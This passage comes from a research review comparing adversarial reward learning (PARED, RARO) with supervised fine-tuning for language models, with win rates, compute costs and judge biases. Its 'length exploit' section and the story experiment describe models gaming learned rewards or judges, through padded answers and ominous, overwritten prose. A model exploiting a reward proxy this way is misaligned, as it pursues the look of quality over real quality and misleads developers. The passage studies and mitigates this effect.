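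To test whether the demonstrations contributed anything beyond the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, Wiliński and colleagues also trained directly on the average of the two scores, without a discriminator. Training the original model this way reached 72.4%, about the same as PARED. Training the model this way after SFT reached 73.8%, worse than SFT alone. The learned reward was therefore useful mainly for refining a model that already imitated the demonstrations fairly well.

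PARED does not seem to work by making the model imitate the demonstrations more closely. After SFT, further training on the learned reward raised the win rate but moved the model's answers further from the demonstrations, as measured on the eight features. When the same training started from the original model, it reduced that distance by 69%.

### The length exploit

Because the weights are readable, Wiliński and colleagues could see that the first discriminator gave long answers higher scores. To test the effect of this, they froze it and trained the SFT model on its reward. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The frozen discriminator then rated a randomly chosen expert answer as more expert-like than a randomly chosen model answer only 7.6% of the time, but the judge preferred this model to the original in only 58.1% of comparisons.

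Retraining the discriminator on recent answers largely fixed the problem. Length rose only from 553 to 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8% (see the table). Once the model's answers became too long, greater length was no longer a sign of an expert answer, so the reward for it could fall. The weights describe the reward at one stage of training, and someone who read the first set as a description of good answers would have concluded that longer answers are better.

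Leaving length out of the features also prevented the exploit, and PARED then scored the same with or without SFT first. It reached 84.6% from both the original model and the SFT model, compared with 79.0% for SFT alone. Wiliński and colleagues judged these answers in a separate batch, so the comparison with SFT alone is only approximate. The results still suggest that PARED's earlier disadvantage without SFT came partly from the poor choice of length as a feature.

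A discriminator can also learn which model wrote an answer instead of what makes the answer good. In a separate experiment, a score based on PARED's features ranked GPT-5.1's demonstrations above another model's answers in about 87% of random pairs. This share fell to 68% when GPT-5.1 wrote both answers and only one followed the instructions used for the demonstrations. The highest-scoring of 16 answers won 58.2% of comparisons with a random alternative, a modest gain.

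### Whether adversarial training replaces SFT

The results on other models and data are mixed. On a different set of prompts, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, the same learner reached 56.1% with SFT, 71.7% with PARED alone and 66.6% with both. A model from Google's Gemma family, trained on the GPT-5.1 demonstrations, reached 50.1% with SFT, 51.7% with PARED alone and 61.8% with both. It reached 75.9% when trained directly on helpfulness and harmlessness after SFT.

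RARO and PARED can therefore replace SFT on a particular set of demonstrations, but they don't replace supervised training altogether, because both started from instruction-tuned models. Damani and colleagues did too, and for stories and Countdown they first ran SFT on the demonstrations. An adversarial method needs the learner to produce some answers worth rewarding, and imitation can teach it to do so with little compute.

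In Orsini and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots, training against an untrained discriminator quickly degraded a policy initialised by behaviour cloning. PARED avoids this by training the discriminator before updating the policy, and by penalising the policy for moving far from its starting point. These precautions probably explain why the benefit of a good starting policy lasts longer in PARED.

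PARED requires considerably more computation than SFT. Its settings specify 1,250 training steps, each using 64 practice answers on a single chip. That comes to 80,000 answers, or 48 million tokens at about 600 tokens per answer, and the model has to generate each answer one token at a time. SFT makes one pass over 4,000 demonstrations, or about 2 million tokens, and can process all the tokens of an answer at once. PARED also uses another model, nine times the size of the learner, to score every answer for helpfulness and harmlessness. For a developer with plenty of demonstrations, SFT is the sensible first step, and an adversarial stage is worth adding only if the improvement justifies the extra computation. The case for adversarial training is stronger with only a few hundred demonstrations.

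Most of these comparisons also depend on the preferences of a judging model. Wiliński and colleagues had the judge read each pair in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as a tie, which removes the effect of position but not a bias toward a certain style or length. Their margins of error do not include the variation between training runs. Each win rate compares a trained model with the original, so win rates of 85.8% and 79.0% do not show how often one trained model would beat the other.

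Damani and colleagues' experiment with stories shows that a judge can prefer writing that imitates human stories poorly. The model trained by reinforcement learning on a judge's verdicts had the highest win rate, slightly above VARL's, even when a different judge did the final test. Yet more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with a tenth of human stories, and about 30% were overwritten, while almost no human stories were. RARO's results on Countdown and mathematics are stronger evidence for adversarial training, because a program checked the answers.
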